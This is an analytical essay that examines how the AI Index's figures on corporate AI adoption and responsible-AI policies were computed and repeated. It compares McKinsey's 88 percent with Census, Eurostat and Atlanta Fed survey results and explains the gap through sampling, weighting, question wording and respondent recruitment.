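One of the 2026 edition's highlights is that the share of businesses with no RAI policies fell from 24 to 11 percent. The figure comes from a question about the effects of such policies, in which "have not implemented RAI policies" was one of the possible answers. According to a footnote, Stanford HAI counted only respondents who selected at least one answer, so the 11 percent is a share of those respondents, not of all businesses or everyone surveyed. Those who left the question blank may include many who did not know whether their company had a policy.

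Some of the 13-point fall is probably real, since it is large for samples of this size. But the second round's respondents worked on or knew about AI governance, risk or investment, and companies that employ such people are more likely to have a policy.

The same highlight says that AI-specific governance roles "grew 17%" in 2025, but in the chart, 17 percent is the share of organizations that give such roles the main responsibility for AI governance. That share rose 3 percentage points, from 14 percent the year before.

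The footnote also matters for the reported benefits of RAI policies. In the 2025 edition, Stanford HAI left out organizations without policies and reported that 42 percent of the rest had seen better business operations. The 2026 edition included them, which lowered the figure for the same 2024 answers to 32 percent, and reported a rise to 36 percent in 2025. Someone comparing the two editions directly would instead see a fall from 42 to 36 percent.

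Excluding organizations without policies from both years removes most of the reported improvement. Among organizations with policies, the share reporting better operations fell from 42 to about 40 percent, and the share reporting more customer trust stayed at about 34 percent. But the share reporting fewer incidents rose from 22 to about 28 percent, and the share reporting better business outcomes, such as revenue, rose from 28 to about 31 percent. More companies had policies in 2025, but the policies did not seem to help operations or trust any more than before.

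## The 88 percent figure beside official statistics, and how it is cited

The US Census Bureau estimated that 19.8 percent of US businesses used AI in the period ending May 3, 2026, as Benaich (2026) notes in *AI adoption in 2026*. McKinsey began its survey the next day and got a figure of 89 percent. The gap is much too large to be chance, and the different kinds of companies surveyed account for only part of it.

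### Four surveys of AI use in companies

The Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey covers 1.2 million US businesses in rotating groups, with each business answering every 12 weeks. Eurostat, the European Union's statistics office, coordinates a survey of enterprises in 32 countries. The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta's Survey of Business Uncertainty asks a broadly representative panel of US executives about their firms. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve Board note, compares the Atlanta Fed's survey with the Census Bureau's.

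The latest Census result below comes from *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, which charts Census data and was published by the consultancy Kent Applied. The European result comes from a Eurostat release covered in Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus firms slow to adopt AI despite steady improvement* (2025).

| Survey | Who is asked | What the question covers | Smallest firm | Weighting | Latest result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
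| McKinsey's State of AI survey | People in 97 countries, mostly senior | Regular use of AI in at least one business function | None stated | Countries' shares of world GDP | 89% (May–June 2026) |
| Census Bureau | US businesses | Use of AI in the last two weeks "in any of its business functions" | 1 employee | Each firm counts equally | 24.6% (September 21 to October 4, 2026) |
| Eurostat | EU enterprises | Use of any of eight listed AI technologies, for any business purpose | 10 employees | Each firm counts equally | 19.95% (2025) |
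| Atlanta Fed | Senior executives at US firms | Use of any of seven kinds of AI technology, including "other" | 1 employee | Employment | 78%, or 69.4% with firms counted equally (November 2025) |

The Census Bureau has changed its question twice in a year. Until November 2025, it asked whether firms used AI in "producing goods or services". The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) reports that when the bureau broadened the question to any business function, the reported share of firms using AI rose almost at once from about 10 to 17 percent.

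The second change came on October 19, 2026. Because of an executive order, the Census Bureau now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI" and explains that this is the new name for AI. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, wonders whether the new name will affect the answers. The question's new examples may matter more than the name. The old examples were mostly technologies, such as machine learning and voice recognition. The new ones are everyday uses, such as marketing and forecasting, which may remind people of AI they would otherwise forget to count. The 24.6 percent in the table predates this change. The first results with the new wording were due on November 5, so part of any rise after that could come from the change in the question.

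### How much company size explains

An invented example shows how far the mix of companies can move a figure. Suppose 1 percent of a country's firms are large and 90 percent of those use AI, while 20 percent of the small firms do. The share of all firms using AI is then:

0.01 × 90% + 0.99 × 20% = 20.7%

Now suppose that large firms make up 37 percent of a survey's sample, which is close to the share in McKinsey's. The same calculation gives:

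0.37 × 90% + 0.63 × 20% = 45.9%

The survey's figure is more than double the true one, even though everyone answered correctly. It is still 42 points below 88 percent. At these rates, a sample would reach 88 percent only if 97 percent of its firms were large.

AI use varies less with firm size in reality than in the example. In Willison's chart of the Census data, which averages six rounds up to early October 2026, 40.7 percent of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 23.3 percent of those with one to four. A sample of only the larger firms would give about 41 percent. McKinsey's billion-dollar companies are bigger than most firms in that group and may well use AI more, but they make up only about a third of McKinsey's sample.

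McKinsey's data also suggests that company size isn't the main reason for its high figure. Stanford HAI's chart of the 2025 answers by company revenue shows that 9 percent of respondents at companies with less than $100 million in revenue said they were not using AI, compared with 6 percent at companies with $1 billion to $4.9 billion. Giving small companies their proper weight would therefore hardly lower the total. The chart counts experiments as use, and a company with $90 million in revenue is much bigger than a typical business. Even so, the smaller companies in McKinsey's sample look very different from those in the Census Bureau's.

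Allen thinks the US surveys probably disagree mainly because of differences in sampling and in the unit counted. The unit matters because firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9 percent of US firms but 56.2 percent of employment, so a figure weighted by employment mostly describes them.

A recent Census working paper, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026), studied the same survey's data on AI and allows a rough test of his explanation. The Culled Criterion, an AI-assisted news site, reports in *Census Data Show AI Spreading Inside Firms Before It Shows in Layoffs* that the paper found 18 percent of firms used AI in late 2025 and early 2026, or 32 percent weighted by employment. The employment-weighted figure is plausible because applying Allen's employment shares to Willison's October 2026 figures gives about 34 percent.

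The Atlanta Fed's employment-weighted figure for about the same time was 78 percent. Weighting by employment removes only 14 of the 60 points between the two surveys. The other 46 must have different causes, so Allen probably overstates the effect of size and understates the other explanations on his list.

### What people count as using AI

One of those explanations is the scope of the survey question. The St. Louis Fed's economists show how much AI use a narrow question can miss. Among EU firms that use AI, about 21 percent use it in production, compared with 35 percent in marketing and sales and 31 percent in organizing business processes. Across European countries, the share of firms using AI for any purpose is on average five times the share using it in production.

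The economists then applied the European pattern to the United States. In early 2025, about 7 percent of US firms told the Census Bureau that they used AI in producing goods or services, which would imply that 34 percent used it for any purpose. But when the Census Bureau broadened its question, only 17 percent said yes. The economists suspect that the Bureau's short list of examples prompts fewer people to say yes than Eurostat's list of eight technologies. Eurostat also excludes firms with fewer than 10 employees, but this makes little difference, because leaving such firms out of the Census figures barely changes them.

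A list of technologies can't be the whole explanation, though, because Eurostat uses one and gets 20 percent for the EU. In *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero, Bloom and colleagues report on surveys of executives in four countries, all using the Atlanta Fed's list. The result for Germany was 65 percent in January 2026. Some of that difference may come from weighting, and Germany may be ahead of the EU average, but executives also seem more inclined than other respondents to say that their firm uses AI.

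They may be counting minor use. In the Atlanta Fed's survey, the most common answer about respondents' own use was up to one hour a week. Allen suggests that Census Bureau respondents, by contrast, may still take the survey's question to mean substantial use, because its original wording was deliberately conservative.

### Who answers

McKinsey probably recruits respondents from volunteers on its website. The Atlanta Fed finds executives itself, phones them to confirm their position and company, and pays them nothing. Yotzov and colleagues consider the lack of payment an advantage, citing research in which up to 80 percent of participants in some paid online surveys were impostors. The Atlanta Fed's panel members mainly answer questions about sales and employment, so an interest in AI had little to do with their joining.

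This makes the Atlanta Fed's survey the best available check on McKinsey's. Both survey mostly senior people and include many large companies. In November 2025, 69.4 percent of the Atlanta Fed's respondents reported using AI. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, fielded a few months earlier, the figure for North America was 90 percent. The 20-point difference is a rough estimate of how much McKinsey's recruitment may raise its figure, although the questions differ and Canadian companies probably account for a little of the difference.

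The Census Bureau also has a low response rate. It sends each round to about 200,000 businesses and gets roughly 20,000 answers, or about 10 percent, which is no better than McKinsey's rate in 2018. But the Census Bureau chose the businesses from a known population, while McKinsey's panel members volunteered. Of the Census Bureau's respondents, 10 to 11 percent say they don't know whether their business uses AI. This may hide some use, but far too little to explain the gap between the Census Bureau's figure and McKinsey's 88 percent.

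Pressure to give the fashionable answer could also affect survey responses. Allen notes that executives may have hesitated to admit using AI when generative AI was new and companies worried about security. More recently, they may feel pressure to report it as a sign of efficiency. This pressure would raise the figures from surveys of leaders, including McKinsey's, but nobody has measured by how much.

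### Dates and countries

A two-week window, like the Census Bureau's, misses a firm that uses AI once a quarter. McKinsey's word "regularly" should also exclude most such firms, so the window probably explains little of the gap. The survey date matters more. In the UK executive survey, the share of firms using AI rose from 61 percent in early 2025 to 71 percent around the end of the year. The EU figure rose from 7.7 percent in 2021 to 13.5 percent in 2024 and 20 percent in 2025, according to data.europa.eu's *Artificial intelligence in Europe*.

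Comparing McKinsey's 88 percent from mid-2025 with the Census Bureau's 24.6 percent from autumn 2026 understates the gap, because the Census figure is more than a year newer. The first result from the broader Census question, in November 2025, was 17.3 percent.

The mix of countries explains almost none of the gap between McKinsey's figure and official statistics. McKinsey's 2025 figures range only from 82 percent in Asia-Pacific to 91 percent in Europe, and restricting its survey to the regions that official statistics cover would slightly widen the gap. Country differences are larger in the executive surveys, where the share using AI ranged from 59 percent in Australia to 78 percent in the United States.

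### Firms, workers and output

About 57 percent of US firms have fewer than five employees, so a count of firms is mostly a count of very small businesses. It is a poor guide to where most people work or where most output comes from. A survey weighted toward large companies is more useful for that, but it provides little information about the typical firm.

Allen recommends the Census survey for the share of US businesses that use AI, and the Atlanta Fed survey as an upper bound on how many workers have access to it. He prefers the Real-Time Population Survey, which asks workers directly, for the share of workers who use generative AI in their jobs. Its figure for November 2025 was about 41 percent.

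In a footnote to the 2021 edition, Stanford's team directed readers to a study based on official Census data. In *AI Adoption in America*, McElheran, Li and Brynjolfsson (2023) used such data to estimate that fewer than 6 percent of US firms used AI in 2017, or 18 percent weighted by employment. The underlying survey went to more than 850,000 firms and had a response rate of 69 percent, according to the paper's 2024 version, *A.I. Adoption in America*.

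The employment-weighted result is close to McKinsey's 20 percent for the same year. This is partly coincidence, since McKinsey's survey also covered other countries and defined use more strictly. Still, the two numbers from the Census data would have helped readers interpret McKinsey's. The 2026 edition's pages on corporate adoption include no Census or Eurostat figure for firms.

### What happens to the number as people repeat it

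Stanford HAI words the 2025 result in several ways. The fullest version is in the chapter text, where "respondents reported" that their organization uses AI in at least one business function. The preceding paragraph names McKinsey. The chapter's highlights give the figure as "88% of surveyed organizations" and omit both McKinsey and the business function. The next sentence in the highlights, on generative AI, mentions the function but gives a percentage of "organizations" without "surveyed".

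Later writers have shortened the claim further. It appears in the United Nations University's summary of the AI Index, in the AI Accelerator Institute's online article *The age of AI evangelism is over* (2026), and in a guide to the Index by the company Digital Applied (2026). Yotzov and colleagues cite McKinsey directly for the figure. The table shows which details each source includes in the passage that gives the number.

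| Source | McKinsey | "Surveyed" or "respondents" | "At least one function" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford HAI, chapter text | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Stanford HAI, chapter highlights | No | Yes | No |
| UNU | No | Yes | No ("in some form") |
| AI Accelerator Institute | No | No | No |
| Digital Applied | No | Yes | Unclear |
| Yotzov and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes |

Digital Applied's sentence is unclear because "in at least one function" comes after the generative AI figure and could apply to both figures or only to that one. The heading above it, "Adoption is universal", contradicts even the 88 percent figure.

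Some sources repeat errors from the highlights, which suggests that people are copying from there. Digital Applied gives the mistaken 70 percent for generative AI, and UNU gives the wrong starting date for the fall in young software developers' employment. *Inside the AI Index* (Lynch, 2026), Stanford HAI's own news summary, also repeats that date but omits the 88 percent. If most people quote the highlights, naming McKinsey and including the business-function qualifier there would help more than another caution in the chapter.

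The AI Accelerator Institute article omits all three details and wrongly attributes to Stanford a warning that the figure includes even one employee's ChatGPT query over lunch. Skepticism about the figure is reasonable, but Stanford HAI gives no such warning in its section on corporate adoption, and a single query shouldn't count as regular use by an organization. The article also puts generative AI use at 53 percent of the global population, a figure that Stanford HAI took from a survey of US adults.

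McKinsey's figure for the previous year, 78 percent, also needs care because it is easy to confuse with the Atlanta Fed's 78 percent. McKinsey's is a share of respondents worldwide in 2024, while the Atlanta Fed's describes US firms in late 2025 and is weighted by employment. Yotzov and colleagues call the Atlanta Fed figure "78% of firms", although Allen gives 69.4 percent when each firm counts equally.

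Writers also drop qualifiers when they cite other data on AI use. According to the summary of the St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), more than half of "all businesses" paid for AI in September 2026. The data come from Ramp, whose spending platform businesses use to make payments. Benaich describes the same result as 55.9 percent of the US businesses in Ramp's transaction sample, and he warns that such data can miss free tools and purchases made elsewhere. He also gives the number of respondents, the dates and the weighting for McKinsey's 2026 result.

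Few writers have room for that much detail. A single sentence can still name the survey and its date, make clear that respondents were describing their own organizations, and keep the low bar for what counts:

> In a 2025 McKinsey survey included in Stanford's AI Index, 88 percent of respondents said their organization regularly used AI in at least one business function.
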